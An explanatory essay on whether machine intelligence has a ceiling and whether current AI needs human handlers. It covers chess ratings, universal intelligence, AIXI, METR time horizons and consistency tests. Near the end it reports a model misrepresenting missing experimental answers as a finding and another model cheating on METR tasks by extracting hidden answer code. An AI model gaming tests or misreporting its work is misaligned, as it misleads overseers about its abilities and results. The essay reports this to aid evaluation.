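# Whether intelligence has a ceiling, and what a world of superhuman AI with human handlers would look like

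## The two claims and the background they need

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that builds machines to do work that requires thought when people do it, such as proving theorems, translating, diagnosing illness and writing software. For most of the field's history, each machine did one such job. Since the early 2020s, the leading systems have been large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and can then attempt almost any task that people can describe in words. Their rapid improvement has revived the old question of whether machine ability has a limit and, if so, whether that limit is near human level or far above it. It also raises the practical question of what people would do alongside machines more capable than they are.

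### What each claim holds

One common view holds that today's AI systems match people only on restricted tasks and need human handlers for the rest. A restricted task is one whose goal, inputs and test of success someone else has fixed, such as solving a given equation or making a program pass given tests. A handler is a person who sets the task, supplies context, checks and corrects the work, or answers for the result. In the strongest version of this view, its holders concede that machines already beat nearly everyone on many restricted tasks, but deny that they do so alone, because somebody chose the problem, noticed when an answer missed the point, and decided whether to rely on it. A record score on a fixed test counts for little against the view, since people wrote the test. Even Landgrebe and Smith, who are about as sceptical of AI as anyone in print, grant in *Why machines will still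 not rule the world* (2026) that language models are "very effective and efficient" at software engineering, provided that someone reviews the output carefully.

The rival view concerns what is possible, and holds that machine capability has no upper bound, or none near the human level. The claim that there is no bound at all is hard to defend. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that even an optimal reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, and could still lose a game whose rules favour the other side. The more modest claim, that limits exist but are far above the best people, is stronger. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, argues for this claim by comparing computers with brains. Engineers can speed a program up with better hardware, or copy it along with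 everything it has learned, and thousands of copies can pool their experience directly. Brains allow none of this, and each advantage grows with computing power. The report concludes that a plateau at or near human intelligence is unlikely, "at least not when considering the intelligence of AI collectives and organizations". The qualification matters because it is easier to believe that a million copies of one good mathematician would outdo every mathematics department than that any single copy would be incomparably cleverer than the original.

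Both views can be true. The best chess programs of 1980 lost to grandmasters, but that put no limit on later programs. And a distant ceiling is no reason to leave today's systems unattended. The views conflict only if whatever confines current AI to restricted tasks is permanent, as Landgrebe and Smith argue. They reason that a trained model is dependable only when new cases come from the same distribution as the cases it learned from. In their view, people and their surroundings never settle into a stable distribution, so the future always differs from the sample, and more computing power cannot make up for a model that nobody can build. If they are right, human-level general intelligence in a machine is impossible and the optimistic view is false. But a person can reject this argument and still accept the restricted-task view as a description of AI in 2026.

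### Where the dispute comes from

The expectation that machines would overtake people is as old as the computer. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for BBC radio, Turing (1951) predicted that once machines began to think, they would soon outstrip human powers. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good explained how this could happen. A machine that far surpassed every human being at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could design a better one, which could design a better one again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that such a machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The Lifeboat Foundation's *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* reprints the passage.

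Two sceptics of 2017 still shape the argument. The technology writer Kevin Kelly, in *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), objected that intelligence has many separate dimensions, all of them finite, and asked what evidence there is that human beings are not already at the maximum. François Chollet, who created the Keras software for building neural networks, argued that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture. His own summary, which Crivello reproduces in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, is that the bottleneck at present is the environment rather than the brain. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, responded in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). It accepted that any mind needs some order in its surroundings, but argued that some problem-solvers are plainly more general than others, since people can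 walk on the Moon and octopuses cannot.

### Four questions in one

Much of the disagreement comes from treating several questions as one. One of them is whether intelligence has any limit at all, and almost everybody thinks it does, including people who take an intelligence explosion seriously. In some mathematical models of an explosion, ability rises to infinity by a definite date, but Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen. He reads the infinity as a sign that the model will stop fitting reality some time before that date.

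The main disagreement is over whether the limit lies near the human level. Kelly raised the possibility that it does but gave little argument for it. Chollet has since argued for it in a post that Towell quotes and disputes in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*. Chollet defines intelligence as a conversion ratio, the amount of general understanding a system gets from a given amount of experience. He thinks this ratio has a best possible value, just as a ball can only get so round, and that humans are already fairly close to it. Towell replies that people may be close to the optimum at learning from few examples and still be poor at holding hundreds of interacting quantities in mind at once, which predicting a protein's shape requires.

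AI might also never reach a distant limit. Progress could stall for lack of data, better chips or better ideas, and Ord warns against assuming that an intelligence explosion would continue until it reached the limits of intelligence. A ceiling is a level of performance that no system can exceed on a stated measure and under stated constraints. A plateau is a long halt in progress that no known limit causes, and it can end.

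None of the above settles who directs the systems. Good already treated this as a separate issue in his condition about docility. Eric Drexler's 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research centre at Oxford, describes AI services at a superintelligent level that remain "guided by concrete human goals". Conversely, systems no cleverer than an ordinary person could escape anyone's effective direction if enough of them ran fast enough.

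### How a modern model works

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, its parameters, and a fixed recipe for combining them with a piece of text. The text comes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In the main phase of training, the model receives a passage and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then looks at the token that did come next and scores the error by how little probability the model gave it. If the probability was one half, the error is 1 bit; if it was one eighth, 3 bits. The program nudges every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller, then moves on, through trillions of tokens. The quantity it drives down is an average:

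$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here *f* is the model, *x* the text so far, *y* the token that followed, and ℓ the error in predicting *y*. The model learns whatever parts of the rules of grammar, arithmetic and law lower its average error, without anyone programming them in.

Developers then add reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, such as a sum or a program with tests, and the training program strengthens whatever led to success. Ord notes that much recent progress has relied on this method and that performance may level off where no automatic check exists. This matters for the restricted-task view because a problem with an automatic check is almost by definition a restricted task.

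A finished model's parameters normally stay fixed during use. The model produces one token, adds it to the text, and runs again. It can write pages of intermediate reasoning before it answers, which takes more computation and often gives a better result. An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools. Software around the model carries out the actions it writes down, such as searching, running a program or sending a message, then feeds the outcome back as new text and repeats until the job is done. Agents became dependable only recently. In *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) dates the change in coding to November 2025. Before then, he had to correct the agent so often that it was not clearly saving him time.

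Researchers measure this computation in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers that can include decimal fractions. A common rule of thumb is that the main training phase takes six FLOP per parameter per token, so a model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so a run of 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP is one order of magnitude bigger, and a run of 6 × 10²⁷ is three.

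Raw counts of operations understate progress, because better algorithms get the same result from fewer operations. Effective compute corrects for this by treating a doubling of efficiency as a doubling of hardware. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing, spending on hardware grows by a factor of about 2.5, and algorithms become about three times as efficient. The product is 11.25, which they round down to tenfold growth in effective compute a year. Ten more years at that rate would multiply effective compute by ten billion. Each factor is uncertain, the uncertainties compound, and nobody knows how much the extra compute would increase ability. Ability might grow in proportion to compute, or each equal step in ability might require ten times as much compute as the last.

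### AGI and ASI

The DeepMind report also defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system at the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. Since current models already exceed people in many respects, the report predicts that the first AGI will be superhuman at many things. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a system that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, is not an ASI because it only plays Go. Both definitions draw on a formal measure of intelligence, which is a system's average score over every task that a computer could pose.

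Genewein and colleagues illustrate ASI by imagining tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably beat them, in perhaps a tenth of the time. The comparison limits the experts to 2010 technology because people grow more capable as their tools improve. With good enough tools, they could build an ASI and have it do the work, which would make the comparison meaningless. This is a higher standard than Good's "ultraintelligent machine", which had only to surpass individuals.

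The report also considers a stricter definition, under which a system counts as ASI when adding a large group of people to it makes practically no difference to the results. The researchers decided against it, partly because it could suggest, wrongly, that humans would no longer be needed. Even if people had no thinking left to contribute, they write, "it still takes humans to use ASI" to produce things that humans find worthwhile.

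### The strongest systems in December 2026

By December 2026 the leading publicly available models included Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Genewein and colleagues list some of what AI had done by then, using a great deal of computing power: it had proved that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time under an external force, produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, translated 500,000 lines of software between programming languages in under two weeks, and found and drafted repairs for nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on GDPx, a set of 206 professional tasks in fields from chip design to law, though they judged it poor at software engineering. In *Fable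 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick (2026), who teaches entrepreneurship, gave Fable one instruction and a small keyboard for which he could find no public programming guide. The model worked out how to control the keys and lights and wrote six playable games. Mollick calls Fable "almost" AGI. His standard is stricter than DeepMind's because it compares the machine with experts, but looser because it covers only work done on a computer. Fable also built him a website about a famously hard literature course. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the model did not identify the problem until he complained. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) of the research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from the group's own work, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

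## What a ceiling on intelligence would be

Whether intelligence has a ceiling depends on how one measures it. As a system improves, its score can reach a maximum and stop, as an exam mark stops at 100%. It can also approach a limit without reaching it, as the running total of ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … approaches 1, or it can grow without bound. The same progress can seem close to a ceiling on one measure and show no sign of one on another. If a student halves her error rate every year, her share of correct answers approaches 100%, while the number of questions she answers per mistake keeps doubling.

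### Chess ratings and perfect play

Chess is a convenient test case, because players have measured skill in it for decades and machines overtook people long ago. The usual scale is the rating system that Arpad Elo introduced around 1960. Glickman (2025), in *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities*, gives the rule that connects ratings with results. If players A and B have ratings *R*<sub>A</sub> and *R*<sub>B</sub>, and a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½, then A's expected score per game is

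$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_A-R_B)/400}}$$

In chess's Elo rating system, a player with a 50-point lead has an expected score of 0.57 per game. The expected score rises to 0.91 with a lead of 400 points, 0.99 with 800 and 0.999 with 1,200. It never reaches 1, but the rating itself has no upper limit. *Becoming the World's Highest Rated Chess Player* (Shah, 2022) proves this for a player who repeatedly beats the same opponent. Each win earns fewer points than the last, and the rating grows without limit but only as fast as the logarithm of the number of games.

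Chess, unlike the rating scale, has a ceiling. Once a player never makes a move that throws away a win or a draw, more thought cannot improve the results against an equally good opponent. Friedel (2026), in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, takes chess to be a draw with best play and guesses that ratings top out at about 4000. Regan (2012), in *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium*, put the figure below 3600. He reasoned that if a grandmaster rated 2800 can draw even one game in fifty against an opponent, the grandmaster's expected score is 0.01, which under Elo's formula puts the opponent less than 800 points ahead. For Friedel's figure to be right, the grandmaster would have to draw only one game in 500. Nobody can stage that match, so the height of the ceiling is a guess. There must be a ceiling, though, because even a player who picks moves at random could play a perfect game by chance. With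 35 legal moves to choose from on each of 40 turns, the probability is at least 1 in 35⁴⁰, which limits the gap between random and perfect play to roughly 25,000 points.

Regan also reached his figure by having a chess program, Rybka 3, grade the moves of rated players. He fitted a line relating their average error to their rating and read off the rating at zero error, which was 3571. This method can create a ceiling of its own, because zero error means only that Rybka rated no other move higher than the one played. A player stronger than Rybka would lose marks whenever the two disagreed. The same problem arises when a machine is graded against the answers of a weaker expert.

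Chess results at the highest level do look like those of a game near its limit. In correspondence chess, where players have days or weeks for each move and can usually consult engines, about 95% of games between the top players end in draws. According to Glickman, their ratings had stagnated so badly that the game's governing body asked him in 2021 to design a new rating system. *Asymmetric reformulation of draw rules in chess* (2026) also gives a draw rate of 95% for the best engines, and up to 65–75% for elite human players, though it notes that professionals often prefer a safe draw to a risky attempt to win.

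But ratings can also stay flat while play improves. Elo's system compares players with one another, so when everybody gets better together, nobody gains points. This seems to have happened after the autumn of 2020, when neural networks made free chess engines much stronger. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026) finds that the draw rate in classical chess soon rose by about four percentage points, with no matching gain in ratings. Players rated 2000 after the pandemic drew about as often as players rated 2144 had before it. The engines have kept improving too. The developers of Stockfish, a leading free engine, report that version 19 gains up to 44 points over version 18. Flat AI scores are therefore weak evidence of a ceiling until one knows what the scores compare and whether the test has any hard questions left.

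### A score for general intelligence

Chess has one goal and fixed rules, but a ceiling on general intelligence would need a measure that covers every kind of task. The best-known candidate, which underlies DeepMind's definitions of AGI and ASI, comes from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007). It starts from the idea that intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that takes in information and chooses actions, including a person or an animal. At each turn, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward from 0 to 1, and the agent replies with an action. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and earns a reward for each correct guess. It should always guess one if the coins are fair, but a good agent will notice if they are heavily biased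 and change its guess.

The agent's overall score is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^{\pi}$$

Here π is the agent and μ is one environment. *E* is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate and that give a total reward of at most 1. *V* is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in μ. *K*(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each environment's reward is multiplied by a weight of 2 to the power −*K*(μ), which is 1/1,024 for a 10-bit program and about a billionth for a 30-bit program. The Σ adds up the weighted rewards over the infinitely many environments in *E*.

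Some uneven weighting is unavoidable, because infinitely many environments cannot all have the same positive weight in a finite total. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. They point out that intelligence tests rely on it too. Nearly everyone asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the measure. The criticism matters because the whole ranking depends on the preference for simplicity, which is an assumption about which worlds an agent is likely to meet.

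The score is a weighted sum that cannot exceed 1, because the total reward in each environment is at most 1 and the weights add up to at most 1. Legg and Hutter capped the rewards because a sum over an endless future might otherwise be infinite. They considered shrinking later rewards by a fixed percentage per step, but an agent that values each step at 95% of the one before will hardly plan more than 20 steps ahead, and some tasks need longer plans. The ceiling therefore comes from how they defined the score and is not a discovery about minds.

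The weighting also has some odd effects. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, gets a very low score, below that of a simple program that keeps a table of which actions have worked well. That is reasonable, since Deep Blue can only play chess. But any single complicated environment has almost no weight, so a machine could become brilliant at running a pharmaceutical company and its score would barely change. A small difference in score may therefore reflect an enormous difference in practical ability.

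### AIXI and the machines below it

Hutter had already described the agent with the highest possible score, which he called AIXI. It starts by treating every computable environment as a hypothesis about where it is, weighted as in the formula above. After each observation, it uses the rules of probability to raise the weight of the hypotheses that predicted the observation well and lower the weight of the others. To choose an action, it works through every possible sequence of future actions and observations, averages the rewards that the hypotheses predict, and picks the action with the best expected total. No agent can score higher, because AIXI maximises the quantity that the score measures.

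Even so, AIXI can do badly in a particular environment. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. A player who says yes gets the note. Any intelligent player will be saying yes every time by the thirteenth note, when the questioner shoots anyone who says yes. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives a more ordinary example, remarking that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI because, unlike a purpose-built system, it starts out knowing nothing about Earth.

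Nobody can build AIXI. Finding the shortest program for an environment would require a general way to tell which programs ever finish running, and no such method exists. Even if one did, the number of possible futures would overwhelm any computer. Real programs can only approximate AIXI, but in principle they can come as close as one likes. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove this in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* for a version of the score that discounts later rewards. Their argument uses a table that lists what AIXI would do in every situation during its first *k* steps. A program that follows the table and then acts arbitrarily falls short of AIXI only by what it loses after step *k*, and a large enough *k* makes that loss as small as desired. AIXI's score is therefore a bound that buildable machines can approach but never reach. The proof offers no practical method for building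 such a program, since nobody can work out the table's entries and the table grows exponentially with *k*. Genewein and colleagues note that brute-force methods of approximating AIXI need very rapidly growing computing power for each equal step up the scale.

The theory does set one limit for every machine, which is how little data it can learn from on average. AIXI's method of prediction makes the fewest possible mistakes on average over all computable environments, with simpler ones counting for more. Faster hardware can't reduce the amount of data this takes, so even a perfect intelligence has to wait for evidence.

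Beyond this, we can learn little from the bound about what engineers could build. It does not show where people are on the scale. Legg and Hutter suspected that a human might not score very high compared with some learning programs, because much of the brain specialises in handling information from the human senses, but they had no data. The score also leaves out the resources an agent uses, such as computing time and energy. They defend this by arguing that a rat with human abilities would be exactly as intelligent as a human, and no more so for having a smaller brain. That seems right as a definition, but such a measure cannot show how far a machine with limited resources would get.

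A further difficulty is that the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, or in the theory's terms, on the reference machine that runs it. Translating from one language to another adds a fixed number of bits, which hardly matters when measuring the complexity of something large but matters a great deal for agents. Leike and Hutter construct a language in which a very short program describes a trap. The trap behaves like a normal environment as long as the agent follows a set rule, and gives no reward ever again after the first deviation. An AIXI that uses this language treats the trap as likely, obeys the rule, and so never finds out that the trap isn't there. The rule can be anything a program could follow. If following it does about as badly as possible, the AIXI scores close to the minimum when judged in an ordinary language. If the rule is "do nothing", an agent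 that does nothing scores close to the maximum when judged in the rigged language.

Leike and Hutter conclude that the score is "entirely subjective". That slightly overstates the problem in practice, because their languages are plainly contrived. Legg and Hutter had expected, plausibly but without proof, that switching between simple reference machines would make little difference to the ranking of very capable agents. Still, nobody has found a way to single out one natural reference machine. The measure has a maximum whichever machine one chooses, but which agent comes near it depends on prior assumptions about what the world is like.

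### Whether intelligence is one quantity

Kelly objects that intelligence has many dimensions. If it is not a single quantity, "more intelligent than a human" may have no definite meaning, and in that case neither does a ceiling at the human level. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, similarly argues that intelligence is not well defined as a comparison between species, let alone measurable on a one-dimensional scale.

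A theorem of Leike and Hutter's partly supports them. It shows that no agent can do at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in some. For any two agents that behave differently, one can construct an environment that rewards the first agent's behavior and punishes the second's. So no machine can be better than people at every possible task, because some possible tasks reward human mistakes. This is why workable definitions of superintelligence refer to the tasks that people care about.

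*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) argues that human intelligence is not general. Evolution fitted people for the tasks that mattered to survival, and they do poorly outside that range without noticing. The paper's main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player in history. An ordinary computer can play far better than he does, so Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that humans are bad at chess and Carlsen is just much less bad than the rest. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have limited amounts of all three and can deal with only a tiny fraction of possible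 problems.

The paper is probably right about people, but this makes a ceiling near the human level harder to believe in. If the best human chess player is bad at chess, the limits of human performance are poor evidence of the limits of the task. The paper itself proposes that the field aim for superhuman performance, with systems that can learn to outdo people at anything important that people do and can also fill the gaps where people are incapable.

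Its case against general-purpose machines is weaker. It relies on the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which states that no learning method beats any other on average across all possible problems. That average weights every problem equally, and the vast majority of problems have no pattern. Under Legg and Hutter's weights, which favour orderly problems, some agents do much better than others. Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a finite supply of energy, spread over infinitely many tasks, leaves nothing for each. But a system that has learned algebra for one task need not learn it again for the next, whereas the conclusion would follow if tasks had nothing in common.

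The best-known answer to the many-dimensions objection is a joke paper dated 1 April. *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017) replaces intelligence with size and "proves" that no machine can ever be larger than a person. One proof is that largeness might mean height, weight, volume, or "the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height", so any machine will be larger than people on some measures and smaller on others. A second is that humans are already universally large, since they can stand on chairs or on one another's shoulders. A third is that no machine could be larger than the same machine together with a human. A container ship is a counterexample to the first two, because it is bigger than a person on every measure that anyone uses, even though size has no official definition. The third is true of the ship and its captain,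 but the captain adds very little to the ship's size.

The parody shows that this type of argument fails, but not that mental abilities tend to go together as height and weight do. In current AI, they often do not. In a typical case, Mollick found that Fable wrote games for an obscure keyboard but needed a person to tell it that its website was joyless. While a system's abilities are this uneven, there may be no single answer to whether it is more intelligent than a person. A system that was ahead on every ability people cared about would be more intelligent, even without a common scale for comparing those abilities.

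Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warn that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, do not rely on a single scale either. In the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they answer "No" to the question "Is 'intelligence' a simple scalar quantity?" They accept that progress can run into bottlenecks and plateaus, but see no reason why these should lie close to the human range. Animal intelligence is not one quantity either, they argue, yet there is a clear qualitative gap between people and chimpanzees. The comparison shows that a large gap can open between minds that no single number describes, but not whether there is room for another such gap above people. Some of the human lead over chimpanzees also comes from accumulated culture, as Chollet would point out, and machines can draw on that culture too.

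### Intelligence and power

The supplement also concedes that gains in intelligence may not always turn into gains in power. Narayanan and Kapoor go further and argue that discussions of AI's effects should focus on power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment, rather than on intelligence. Their distinction is useful even if intelligence matters a great deal, because power also depends on information, materials, time, other people's cooperation and the strength of the opposition. Even a perfect chess player will lose to a good enough opponent if it starts without its queen.

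Genewein and colleagues make the same point about superintelligence, which they describe as "neither omniscient nor omnipotent". Measurements have finite precision, so some things remain unpredictable. Building things takes time and energy, and some logically possible arrangements of matter may be physically impossible to make. Experiments on living things or whole economies can only go as fast as the processes they study, unless a simulation can replace them. But Genewein and colleagues warn against deducing too much from these limits, which don't show whether a superintelligence could cure ageing or restore the pre-industrial climate.

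A ceiling on intelligence would not put any particular ceiling on power. Even if every machine reasoned as well as possible, a million of them would get more done than one, and a machine in charge of a factory could do more than a machine with only a keyboard.

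## The claim that AI is human-level only on restricted tasks

The uneven abilities of current systems give the restricted-task view much of its appeal. Written out in steps, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. AI systems do excellent work when someone else has fixed the goal, the inputs and the test of success.
2. Most jobs also require people to choose goals, keep track of a situation for months, notice their own mistakes and act in the physical world.
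3. Current systems cannot do these things dependably.
4. So a person has to do them.

The argument depends on step 3, which people who make it often leave out. If the machine could do all of a job, nobody would need a handler, however varied the job was. The word "dependably" is also vague, because the reliability needed varies by task. An assistant that is right nine times in ten is useful for suggesting headlines but too unreliable to pay invoices.

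Working towards somebody else's goal does not by itself set machines apart from people. An architect works to a client's wishes, but that doesn't make architects competent only on restricted tasks. The client can leave a lot unsaid, because a good architect will include stairs without being told, ask about the budget, and object if the plot floods every spring. A useful way to judge AI is therefore by how much a person still has to supply before its work is any good.

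### What handlers do

The handler's role is really a bundle of jobs, and some have shrunk much more than others.

- Choosing the problem. People still do nearly all of this.
- Describing the problem. Loose instructions now often suffice. Mollick asked Fable 5.2 for "the most impressive thing I can share with people", added a few vague requirements, and got a video with a twist ending that he rates at about the level of a human expert.
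- Supplying context, such as house rules and what went wrong last time. An agent can search files for this, so the job has shrunk wherever somebody wrote the information down.
- Breaking the work into steps. Agents now do most of this. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* describes research agents that receive a goal, plan the steps, run several processes in parallel and correct errors as they go.
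- Carrying out the steps on a computer. People used to copy code out of a chat window, run it and paste the error message back. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took roughly 75 minutes.
- Producing the text, code or design. According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*, AI wrote 25% of Google's new code in October 2024, 50% by the autumn of 2025 and 75% by the time of the article.
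- Checking and correcting. Google's developers still review that code, and the more code AI writes, the more there is to review.
- Acting in the physical world, for instance by running an experiment or visiting a site.
- Answering for the result. Better models do not change this job, which concerns who pays or apologises when something goes wrong.

People's share of the work has shrunk mostly in the middle of the process. They still decide what to do and judge the results, and the best evidence for the restricted-task view comes from those two stages.

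### Long tasks with a fixed test

Step 1 of the argument can make a restricted task sound small, but some are enormous. METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures size by how long a task takes a person. Its researchers introduced the "50% time horizon" in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They time people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, have a model attempt the same tasks, and fit a curve to its successes and failures. In simplified form, the curve is

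$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here *t* is the time a task takes a person, *p* is the model's chance of completing it, and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The horizon, *h*, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. It measures the difficulty of the work, not how long the model runs, which may be much less.

The horizon has grown quickly. The January podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (AXRP, 2026) gives 4 hours 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents new measurements that METR published in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, puts GPT-6 Astra's horizon at about one working week and the doubling time at roughly 3.6 months. A week's work requires planning, keeping track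 of what has been tried, and abandoning approaches that fail, all of which the argument assigns to the handler.

But a model works dependably only on tasks much shorter than its 50% success horizon. If the horizon were 40 hours and β were 1, for illustration, the model would succeed 80% of the time on ten-hour tasks. It would reach 99%, the more relevant rate for a manager who wanted to stop checking its work, only on tasks of about 24 minutes or less.

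The tasks are also tidier than most work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes people for sharing a chart about software tasks as evidence that AI may soon replace a large share of office workers. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares estimates based on METR's data with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the METR-based estimates are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. A ten-hour estimate would correspond to about 18 minutes of real work at OpenAI and 15 at Google. The ratios depend on how Naam converts between measures, but no plausible correction would close the gap.

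The strongest case against dismissing restricted tasks comes from mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, as Retraction Watch (2026) reports in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, says in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. These tasks were restricted, because each came with a question and mathematicians agree on what counts as a proof. Yet the handlers did almost none of the reasoning, on problems that had defeated specialists.

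The AI still needed some handling before and after it worked on the 4,000 problems. Somebody had to assemble them, and since only about 9% led to a manuscript with a solution or progress, something had to separate the successes from the failures. A computer can do much of that sorting in mathematics, but in most jobs no program can tell a good result from a bad one.

### Easy questions, asked many times

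Step 3 is about dependability, and the most direct way to test it is with easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 of them. In one, the model has to look at a picture of coffee mugs and count those in front that have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three variants that change names, order or layout but keep the logic. Eighteen models answered every question six times, without tools.

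The five best models gave the right answer on 96% to 98% of single tries. The stricter score is the chance of getting a whole family right four times over, which means 16 correct answers out of 16. On that score the same five averaged 86%, and the leader, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92%. The rule is harsh on small lapses. If a model answers a question correctly *c* times out of six, the chance that four answers drawn from the six are all correct is

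$$\binom{c}{4}\Big/\binom{6}{4}$$

If a model answers a question correctly in five of six tries, its score on that question is 5/15. One wrong answer therefore lowers the score from 100% to 33%, even though the model answered correctly in 83% of its tries.

Anyone who sometimes makes mistakes, human or model, will do worse under such a rule. Four people tried each original question using only pen and paper, and they were right 91% of the time on the 136 originals in the final test. A person with that accuracy, making errors independently, would get four different questions in a row right only about 68% of the time. Kelly and colleagues did not give people the 16-answer version, so the exam is not evidence that models are less consistent than people on easy questions. Its selection rules also favour people. The researchers kept a question only if at least one model from mid-2026 had failed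 it, and kept a family of questions only if at least three of the four people had solved its original. A model's error rate on this exam is therefore much higher than its error rate on easy questions in general.

The models' failures on the exam are real, persistent and different from human ones. On average, about half of the shortfall on the strict score came from questions that a model got wrong all six times. Models almost always solved the logical deductions, which the human raters found hardest, but often failed at counting objects, which the raters found easy. Different models also tend to fail the same questions. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant but mostly got the other three right. If a handler uses a second model to check the first, it may well repeat a mistake that a person would spot immediately.

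The scores are moving fast, though. Claude Fable 5.1 got 50% on the strict measure and Fable 5.2 got 74%.

### Noticing mistakes

The day after posting its manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three of them over a sign error. Neither the model nor any checks the company ran before publication had caught it. This supports the claim that someone or something other than the author has to check the work.

It does not show that the checker must be a person. Lean, a program that verifies proofs written in a formal language, accepts a proof only if every step follows, so it would normally reject an argument with a wrong sign in the middle. The Xena Project (2026), which promotes the use of Lean among mathematicians, found that about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check. For those papers, a reader only has to check that the formal statement matches the question mathematicians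 were asking, which is much less work than reading the proof.

The true error rate is unknown and may be higher than three in 722, because experts cannot read hundreds of research papers overnight and more errors may turn up in the papers without formal proofs. Human mathematicians also get signs wrong and withdraw papers. The episode is better evidence about responsibility than about ability, since the company, not the model, had to take the papers down.

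Other mistakes are harder for a program to catch. In a test at Epoch AI, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that it then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models' abilities. Every line of its code could have been correct, because the error was in how it interpreted the results, which Lean can't check.

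A model can also pass a test without doing the task. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended heavily on how METR counted the model's attempts to cheat. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. A handler who looked only at the final score would think such a system more capable than it is. Step 1 of the argument therefore needs the qualification that a fixed test of success helps only if it is hard to pass without doing the task.

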